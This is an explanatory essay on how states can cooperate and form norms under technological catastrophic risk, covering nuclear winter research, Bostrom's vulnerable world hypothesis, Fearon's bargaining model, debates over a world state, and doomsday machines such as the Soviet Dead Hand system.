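# International Cooperation and Norm Formation under Global Catastrophic Risk from Technology

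## What does it mean for one state to be able to threaten the whole planet?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or ruin a large share of humanity. The standard example is a war in which the United States and Russia fire most of their nuclear weapons. Existential risks are the global catastrophic risks that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Nature has always posed a few global catastrophic risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but states have been adding to them since 1945. Research on international cooperation under these risks examines how states can deal with one another once they own, or may soon own, technologies that could kill their own people as well as everyone else's. It considers whether such states can still go to war or threaten it, and whether they can agree not to build some technologies.

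In December 2022 the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk in law as the risk of events big enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The statute is in the U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security*, and its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies.

### The vocabulary

Most of the other terms come from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them, not that there is chaos. For example, in March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but nobody could make Russia obey.

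States without a common authority often resort to coercion, the use of threats to change what another state does. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose Cold War writings shaped the subject, distinguished coercion from brute force, in which a state simply takes what it wants. *Coercion Theory* (2020), written for military readers, says that in Schelling's account coercion works through "a kind of violent communication about intentions and commitment". Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop another state from acting, such as the American promise to answer an attack on a NATO ally. Compellence is a threat meant to make another state give something up or change course, as when John F. Kennedy demanded in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. A deterring state can wait for the other side to move first, but a compelling state usually has to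 take some action and continue it until the other side gives way.

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour that states expect each other to follow, whether or not it is law. One example is the expectation that armies will not use poison gas. Academics usually define a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2017). *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* (E-International Relations) notes, following the political scientist Audie Klotz, that norms need not be moral.

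Arms control means agreed limits on building, testing, deploying or using weapons. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. Under New START, inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and counted the warheads on missiles they selected.

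### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, puts the world's stock of nuclear warheads at about 12,500, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia and the United States hold nearly nine in ten of the current warheads. The blast, heat and prompt radiation would kill people in and around the targets, but most of the planet is not a target. The argument that a nuclear war would endanger countries not involved in it is based mainly on the effects of smoke.

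Carl Sagan and four colleagues brought this idea to the public in 1983 under the name "nuclear winter". The chain of events begins when a nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can set things alight kilometres away. The blast wave that follows wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble, though it can also blow some fires out. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather allows, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot, sooty air rising from it.

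How long the soot stays in the air depends largely on how high the column rises. In the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, rain and settling clear soot away in days or weeks. In the stratosphere above it, there is no rain and air mixes little between levels, so soot can stay for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which helps keep it aloft.

As the soot spreads around the globe, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, though the oceans may stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. Rainfall patterns shift within 10 to 14 days. Smoke and nitrogen oxides damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light gets through. Crops receive less light, warmth and water in both hemispheres, which is why *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* plans food production for New Zealand,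 an unlikely target, with all its foreign trade cut off. Trade matters because whether poor harvests lead to famine depends on markets and governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water and power systems far from any explosion.

Estimates of the global death toll from a nuclear war depend on how much soot it produces. Climate modellers often assume 5 million tonnes from a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million from one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses both figures to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Hunger would kill far more people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2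 billion people could die after an Indian-Pakistani war and over 5 billion after an American-Russian one. They also cite Reisner and colleagues, whose model produces less soot, spreads it less widely and predicts milder effects. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, add that in the high estimates most victims live in countries that were not bombed.

### What the National Academies found

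In its defence act for 2021, Congress asked for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the review in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It sets out four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 in a more moderate strategic exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. The scenarios assume that a state would fire about half its arsenal and hold back the rest. Some earlier studies assumed that it would fire everything, or used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads that no longer exist.

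The National Academies committee did not estimate a death toll from nuclear war. It ran no models of its own and did not connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. It followed the chain of events through six stages, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and assessed how much is known about each. It found the climate physics in the middle stages fairly well understood. The largest uncertainties were in fires and their emissions, and in the effects on human societies and on what ecosystems provide. Nobody has good maps of how much there is to burn in a modern city, and the cities that burned in the 1940s may be poor guides to ones built of other materials. Another major unknown is how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. The effects on society depend on how people, markets and governments react. Because errors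 at each stage carry over into the next, the committee thought that precise figures for any given war were out of reach for now.

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the literature largely agrees that a great deal of soot in the upper troposphere and stratosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, but disagrees about whether the soot would get there. Ross reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that it would, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. This disagreement makes the cooling uncertain, which does not mean it is unlikely. Ross suspects that the laboratories' stake in nuclear strategy has something to do with their doubts. That may explain who picks which assumptions, but measurements would be more helpful in settling how high the smoke from a burning suburb rises.

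The committee recommended a coordinated programme to compare models. No federal agency has developed a research programme, and there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October lecture at Stanford by Brian Toon, one of Sagan's co-authors in 1983. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* states that a United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027. For now, it seems reasonable to think that a large nuclear war might well cause famine on every continent, and that no government could count on escaping it.

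### Engineered pathogens and advanced AI

Congress also ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and AEI's *Global Existential Risks* lists the six hazards it covers. A single state's decisions could matter a great deal for three of them: nuclear war, severe pandemics (including any that come from synthetic biology) and AI. The other three are asteroids and supervolcanoes, which nobody causes, and climate change, which comes from the small contributions of billions of people.

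The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and the fear is that someone could engineer a worse pathogen. Leading states ran large biological weapons programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that progress in biology keeps reducing the money, skill and equipment such work needs. They describe a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill. They also report that leading biologists warned in 2024 against making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. Such bacteria might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Estimates of the danger differ widely. One paper in the review describes the chance of extinction from an engineered agent as "extremely low", while the philosopher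 Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

The same review gives three ways AI could lead to catastrophe. States could wage more destructive wars with it or escalate conflicts by accident when using it; it could speed up dangerous work in other sciences, including biology; or its makers could lose control of a system that plans better than they do. The extreme case of losing control involves artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Many researchers think this outcome is highly unlikely, but in a survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or something equally bad.

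| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build it? | Nine states have; the materials are scarce and costly | States, and perhaps small groups in future | A few companies, and the states that host or fund them |
| Can the builder aim the harm? | The blast, yes; the soot, no | The release, yes; the spread, hardly | As a weapon, yes; after a loss of control, no |
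| Is the builder spared? | From the blast, if nobody retaliates; from the cooling, no | Only with some protection that others lack, such as a vaccine | Only for as long as it keeps control |

The entries under AI are the least certain, because no one has yet built the system in question. They also don't show that a trained AI model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, whereas plutonium is a bulky, radioactive metal that a state must produce by the kilogram.

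### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it was luck that nuclear weapons were grey. If a nuclear bomb could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have used it on one city after another.

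Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups on their territory from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake, which is close to what international relations scholars mean by anarchy. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even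 if they suffered greatly as a result.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by what drives the destruction:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can bring it about.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to fire before the other did.
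- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to ruin.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who use it set off a disaster that none of them expected. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind.)

Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warns against relying too heavily on governance, which in Bostrom's scheme could extend to worldwide surveillance and something like a world government. Their disagreement is largely about Type 1, where the danger comes from individuals. Relations between states fall mostly under Type 2a, so a reader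 can share Hanson's doubts about easy nukes and still think that rival governments might have reasons to do something disastrous.

### On purpose or by accident

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the mistake had been in the earlier calculation.

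Bostrom then considers a variation in which the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and knew that another ten years of study would settle the matter. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the disaster, and bad luck would have played a part, but rivalry would have pushed them into a gamble that they would have declined if all sides could have agreed to wait. Bostrom therefore classes this case as Type 2a. Type 0 covers only cases in which well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead, and been wrong.

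A state that can destroy everyone on purpose can use that ability to bargain, provided others believe it might act. A state that might destroy everyone by accident is not making a threat, and its rivals cannot deter it from an outcome it already wants to avoid. They have to persuade or force it to change what it builds, perhaps years before there is anything to use, and it may sincerely tell them that the risk is small. Loss of control over an AI system would be a danger of this kind. Engineered pathogens could pose either kind of danger, since the same agent could be released as a weapon or escape from a laboratory by accident.

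Nuclear winter makes nuclear weapons a less clear case of deliberate destruction than they seem. A government that ordered an attack on an enemy's cities would intend the fires, but not the famine that the resulting nuclear winter could cause at home. For almost four decades, planners may not have known about this risk. Malhotra and Jaworek report that when Sagan's group published its work, nuclear experts at the US Defense Department admitted "with chagrin" that they had never considered the soot from burning cities.

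## Does the power to destroy everyone make war between states untenable?

If no government can count on escaping the effects of a large nuclear war, the world may not be able to go on for long as a collection of armed states with nobody above them. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), argues that it can't. Craig, who teaches international relations at Cardiff, builds on a line of thought that dates from 1945 and goes roughly as follows:

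1. Under anarchy, a major war between states is always possible.
2. Several states have nuclear arsenals, and a major war between them could now destroy everyone.
3. Every year therefore carries some chance of such a war, and even a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty if it continues for long enough.
4. So if humanity is to survive, either anarchy or the weapons must go.

Since nobody can uninvent the weapons, Craig concludes that anarchy must end. Premise 2 is stronger than the science supports, because billions of people would survive even under the highest published estimates of famine deaths. But a war that killed half of humanity would be bad enough for the argument to keep most of its force.

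People who call war between nuclear powers untenable may mean that starting one would be irrational, that the present system of nuclear threats can't last long without disaster, or that this system is morally intolerable. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A false alarm might start a war that no sane government would choose, and a system of nuclear threats might last for centuries without disaster and still be morally wrong.

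### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of war is p every year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one war in n years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of war within a century is about 63 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent.

| Yearly risk | War within 10 years | War within a century | War within 1,000 years | Chance of 66 years without war |
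|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 94% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 52% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) introduces similar figures from the researcher Max Roser, but cautions against taking them as exact, especially the assumption that each year's risk is independent of the others.

The annual probability of nuclear war, p, is hard to estimate. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes how Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, tried breaking it into steps. He looked only at wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba, and found three events that could have led to such a crisis: the American missiles that went to Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. These gave a rate of 6 per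 cent a year. He put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at 33 per cent, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10 and 50 per cent. Multiplying the three gives between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year. Other routes to nuclear war would add to that, but the last step is mostly a judgement about a single crisis, in 1962.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several kinds of evidence to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent between any states and 0.38 per cent between the United States and Russia. If those rates held for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be about 67 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. The estimate for the United States and Russia is closer to the kind of war Craig's argument concerns, but it still includes wars that might stop after a few warheads.

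The absence of nuclear war so far only loosely limits estimates of its annual risk. Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war, and by his count the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row. Such a run would be extremely unlikely if the risk were 10 per cent a year, but unsurprising at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, as the last column of the table shows. Hellman therefore thinks 10 per cent is almost surely too high, and he tries to estimate only the order of magnitude. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists he also rules out one in a million, because it would mean that deterrence as now practised would work for about a million years.

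The assumption of a constant risk is false, because the danger in October 1962 was far greater than in an ordinary month. Such fluctuations matter little, since the total risk for a century depends almost entirely on the average, but a long-term trend matters a great deal. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of a war would be about 14 per cent for all time. So premise 3 holds only if anarchy keeps the risk above some floor. Craig's earlier essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) gives reasons to expect one. As long as states with arsenals have conflicts, a warning system may fail, a leader may panic, or a third party may provoke one side. The essay also quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who said of deterrence that "it can't last out the necessary timespan", by which he meant until the death of the sun. These are good reasons to think that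 the floor is above zero, but they don't show how high it is, and a floor of one in a million a year would leave plenty of time to find a better arrangement.

The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. The Cuban crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline, which probably made later crises safer, though a government that gets its way by taking risks may well take more of them. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the calculation. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a risk of about 63 per cent over a century, and 0.1 per cent gives about 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the two yearly risks are equally likely should average these results and put the risk for the century at about 36 per cent. Averaging the yearly risks first would give 42 per cent, which is too high.

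Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, responds to Joseph Nye, who holds that people born later should have about as good a chance of surviving, and of enjoying the other things that matter, as people alive today. Nye thinks a suitably restrained practice of "just deterrence" can honour this duty, while Rohlfing considers just deterrence a myth. If the risk of war is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance that peace lasts is 78 per cent over 25 years and 47 per cent over 75 years. It is hard to call those equal chances for people born at different times, so Nye's position seems to require a risk that is very low or falling. Doyle's objection, in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, would hold even if the risk were tiny. Doyle argues that a liberal democracy that relies on nuclear weapons to protect its constitution has to violate parts of that constitution to do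 so, and that it ends up in the same position towards international law.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Whether a government could rationally start a war is a separate question, which most scholars approach through the work of the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight instead of negotiating. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce.

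In the model, states A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole stake. Whoever wins, war causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, measured as shares of the stake. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + c_B. The shares between these two points form the bargaining range, which is never empty as long as war causes any losses.

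If state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against state B, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 per cent of the stake, then A expects 50 per cent of the stake from fighting and B expects 30 per cent. Both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent.

Now suppose that war would do each side harm equal to the value of the whole stake. Fighting is then worth −40 per cent of the stake to A and −60 per cent to B, so each would rather hand over everything than fight. Both prefer every possible split to war, and the model no longer predicts who yields. In this example, that already happens once the harm from war exceeds 60 per cent of the stake for A and 40 per cent for B. Military strength, which set the terms when war was less harmful, no longer affects them. In this sense it would be irrational to start a ruinous war, but also to resist a demand if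 the other side were certain to attack in response.

In the model, the costs of war are relative to the stake, so even a nuclear war may not seem so costly to a government that expects to be overthrown and killed if it gives way.

### Why rational states might still fight

Fearon finds two main reasons states might miss a bargain that both would prefer to war. The first is that governments have private information about their own forces and willingness to fight, and a motive to lie about it, since they gain by exaggerating. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans gave this little weight because Russia had reason to say it whether or not it was true, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were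 almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but could hardly tell Russia how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

If war is destructive enough, part of this problem disappears. In Fearon's illustration, two players bargain over $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. If war would cost each player $100 instead, even one certain of victory would gain nothing by fighting. Governments could still wrongly believe that a war would stay small, or that the other side would back down at the last moment. Fearon shows that the only convincing way to signal resolve may be to do something that carries a real risk of war.

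The other reason is that states can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that A would win 90 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 30 per cent if it waited, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stake by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets more than 80 per cent of the stake, but B will refrain only if A gets less than 40. No division is stable, although many would leave both better off than war. A secure second-strike capability helps because it means that even the side that strikes first would suffer heavily. Anything that made a disarming first strike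 look feasible would revive the problem.

Rising powers create a similar difficulty. If A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30 to 80 per cent, A can offer B the entire stake this year, but it cannot bind itself to make modest demands afterwards. B may therefore attack now, while it is still strong. On this account, B fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect A to attack later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the website LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a race for artificial superintelligence (ASI). A state about to build ASI could promise to share the benefits, but it would soon be able to break the promise, and the essay argues that there is a significant risk that rivals would attack before the state succeeded. The argument seems right but incomplete, since the rivals would also have to believe that the technology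 was close and that an attack would stop it.

Fearon also mentions stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars. Powell (2006) treats these cases as commitment problems too.

None of this lets us predict when a war will happen. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, the bargaining model fits quite well with the arithmetic of yearly risk, because rational governments that know the costs can still run a small chance of war in each crisis, and the chance of at least one war grows as crises accumulate.

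### Repair, reform or revolution

There is less agreement on how much the world would have to change to reduce the risk. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, divides the answers into three schools in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024). Repairers regard nuclear weapons as one more military innovation, which states can handle with better strategy and forces. Reformers would keep sovereign states with no government above them, but want those states to rely on deterrence, supported by diplomacy and arms control. Revolutionaries hold that survival requires major changes in the world's political order. Deudney shares this view, which he calls nuclear one-worldism. It dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960, before either superpower had many weapons, and has had much less influence on governments since. He also complains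 that academics use "the nuclear revolution" to mean the adoption of deterrence, which he considers a moderate reform.

Kenneth Waltz is the leading optimist among those who would leave international anarchy in place. In 1959 he wrote that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it", which is close to premise 1. He later decided that nuclear weapons do prevent it. As Craig summarises the position, the results of a nuclear war are so terrible and so obvious that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war, and efforts to stop the weapons spreading are futile or worse. The long peace between the great powers supports Waltz's view, although fear of the bomb is not the only possible explanation. In Fearon's terms, Waltz is betting that nobody could misjudge how destructive a nuclear war would be. That is a reasonable bet about wars that governments choose, but it is much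 less reassuring about false alarms and unauthorised launches, and more nuclear states would mean more chances for both. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs and twenty would make 190, even if most of the pairs have nothing to fight about.

The arms controllers accept that deterrence works most of the time, but worry about accidents, haste and crises that escalate. They want forces that look less threatening, agreements that settle disputes, and more time for leaders to decide. In effect they are trying to lower p. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the risk over a century from 63 per cent to 10 per cent without changing any state's sovereignty, and nothing in the numbered argument shows that this can't be done. Step 4 omits the possibility that humanity could keep both anarchy and the weapons and make the combination much safer.

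Critics of this programme include the strategist Colin Gray, whom Deudney quotes as calling arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Craig worries that states under anarchy can later abandon anything they agree to. Recent history partly supports Craig, since the United States and Russia have let most of their Cold War agreements collapse. Deudney blames the governments that gave up on the agreements rather than the agreements themselves, which reduced the danger while they lasted. But the risk still accumulates if it falls for thirty years and then climbs again.

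### The case for a world state

Albert Einstein was among the prominent people who called for a world state right after the Second World War, arguing that nothing less could prevent a third. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the period, had once dismissed world government, but by about 1960 hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles had persuaded him that it was necessary. According to Craig, Morgenthau reasoned that a state could cheat by hiding a few nuclear weapons, which could be decisive in a disarmed world. No state would therefore disarm unless it was sure that all the others had, and only an authority above them all could guarantee that. Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government".

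Morgenthau saw no way to achieve a world state. He thought the superpowers would not submit to a common authority until they had settled their contest for power, as the failure of the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy had suggested. That left unilateral disarmament or conquest, and he rejected both. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, at one point proposed a war on the Soviet Union as the only way to bring about world government in time. Deudney classes Morgenthau's position as "tragic" one-worldism because Morgenthau considered a world state both necessary and impossible.

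Craig defends what he calls a Weberian world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. It alone would have to possess the weapons of war, because otherwise it could not make a nuclear power obey. The theorist Alexander Wendt argues that such a state is bound to form, because peoples will find that they can't secure recognition and independence without one. He may be right, but his prediction is little help without a date, since the danger grows every year.

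### Restraint without a world state

Deudney agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons and anarchy are incompatible, but disagrees about what should replace anarchy. *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016), an interview, explains why a world state can't form in the usual ways. Most states grew by conquest, but nuclear weapons make rivals easy to destroy but hard to conquer. Others formed against an outside enemy, which the planet doesn't have. Deudney therefore distinguishes world government from a world state. States could bind one another with increasingly strong restraints without handing nuclear weapons to anyone.

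His 2024 chapter sketches how this would work and calls the arrangement "whole earth security". States would first make a complete inventory of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, stop making plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment. They would then dismantle all deployed weapons. Each member would keep only the means to rebuild some, at heavily protected sites of the same design, monitored by the other members. A government that wanted to use nuclear weapons would first have to build them, so everyone else would have time to notice and respond. Test bans and open laboratories would slow the search for new weapons. More than one authority would have to approve any nuclear use, and leaders who broke the rules would face criminal courts. Any central body would have at most a minimal armed force, and members would be free to leave.

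Craig replies that someone would have to run the inspections and deal with violators, and that only the United States could do it. Deudney had earlier written, with John Ikenberry, in favour of a "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig argues that Moscow and Beijing would see such an order as a Pax Americana, a peace on American terms, and refuse to join. An order without them would solve nothing, he says, because if Russia then invaded the Baltic states, the new government would have to give in or fight a nuclear power, and so would need to keep its own arsenal. This would bring back anarchy between states and also create the hierarchy that Deudney wanted to avoid.

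This argument works better against the liberal, American-led version than against the 2024 one, in which the members watch each other and nobody is in charge. The problem of hidden weapons affects both. Deudney's rebuilding sites partly address it, because a state with ten secret warheads would still face rivals who could rearm, provided the sites survived the first attack. But Craig's own proposal meets the same resistance. A Russian government that refuses American inspectors will not surrender its whole arsenal to a world state unless it has a large say in running it, and neither will Washington. Craig recognises this and calls for the nuclear powers to compromise before a nuclear war, because afterwards would be too late. Deudney once expected that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he thought it might just as easily lead to more arms racing and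 more nuclear use.

### Could a world state become a prison?

Immanuel Kant wanted perpetual peace but did not go as far as recommending a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains that he thought it might become tyrannical. When there are many states, neighbours can bring down a tyrant and subjects can escape abroad, but rebels against a world tyranny would have nowhere to hide and no outside help.

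Craig's essay offers two answers. The first is that Kant lived before war could kill everyone, so going without a world state looked less dangerous than it does now. The second, which comes from Deudney, is that rulers have always used foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and martial law, and a world government would have no foreign threats to cite. This is partly right, but a government whose main job is to find hidden bombs would have a permanent excuse for searching people's homes and laboratories. Deudney doesn't think the lack of foreign threats would make a centralised world state safe. He stresses that governments have killed their own citizens on a huge scale, so he wants to prevent any one person or group from controlling the use of force.

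The same arithmetic applies to a world state. An inescapable tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe, since it could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If a world state had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming one, the chance over a century would be about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure any better than they know the risk of nuclear war, and Craig accepts that the fear of tyranny is justified. He wants people to work on ways to keep a world state from becoming tyrannical, instead of settling for an arrangement he thinks can't work.

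### Why states have not sought existential security

The nuclear powers have adopted none of these remedies, and Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, asks why. "Existential security" here means protecting humanity's survival and long-term future, rather than protecting one state from another. Lewis-Jones argues that survival can't be governments' real motive for keeping nuclear weapons, though they say it is, because deterrence puts survival at risk, and cites a wargame of a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange.

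Lewis-Jones's explanation draws on "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Familiar routines can meet that need even when they are dangerous. Hostility to the Soviet Union helped Americans define who they were, and NATO declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. On this view, disarmament would make a state physically safer but take away part of its identity. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to build "common security", in which rivals seek safety together rather than against each other. He hopes to persuade liberal states that threatening mass slaughter contradicts the values they profess at home, and thinks illiberal states could join if the arrangement protected their national power.

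Identity probably plays some part in states' reliance on deterrence, but Lewis-Jones goes too far in calling that reliance inexplicable without it. Fearon's commitment problem would produce much the same behaviour in governments that care only about survival. Each might gladly disarm if the others did, but none can be sure that they would. The two explanations imply different responses to much more reliable inspection. A government that only feared cheating should become readier to disarm, whereas one attached to being a nuclear power would look for another reason to refuse.

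## Can a state coerce others with a threat that would also destroy itself?

In Fearon's bargaining model, a state that faces a ruinous war would give up everything in dispute rather than fight an opponent that was certain to attack. But if the war would ruin the opponent too, the opponent has good reason not to attack, and both sides know this. If the Soviet Union had demanded Alaska in 1970 under threat of an all-out nuclear strike, the United States would almost certainly have refused, because American retaliation would have destroyed the Soviet Union and no Soviet leader wanted Alaska enough to accept that.

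A threat works only if the target sees a fair chance that the state making it will carry it out, which is hard to believe when doing so would also destroy that state. Strategists call this the problem of credibility. Retaliation has the same problem in a milder form. A government that has already lost its cities has less to lose by firing back, but firing back would not save anyone. Cold War strategists proposed two ways to make such threats more credible. A state could take the decision away from humans, or it could threaten to create a risk of disaster rather than a certain one.

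### Doomsday machines

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case in 1960. His doomsday machine was an imaginary device that could kill everyone on Earth, wired to a computer that would set it off if sensors detected a forbidden act, such as several nuclear explosions over the United States. No leader would have to choose suicide, so an enemy could not hope that one would back down. Kahn, who did not want anyone to build the machine, used it to show that a deterrent can be as frightening and as certain as possible and still be unacceptable, because one fault or misjudgement would kill everybody.

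The Soviet Union built a milder system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, which may still be active in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, the system gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A person therefore still made the final decision, and the threat was only of retaliation.

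Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automatic launch could also help an aggressor. They gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. Results from all three groups gave some evidence that automated threats are more credible or make people more willing to back down, though the results were somewhat inconsistent. In a real crisis, the target would also want proof that Moscow had switched the system on and could not switch it off.

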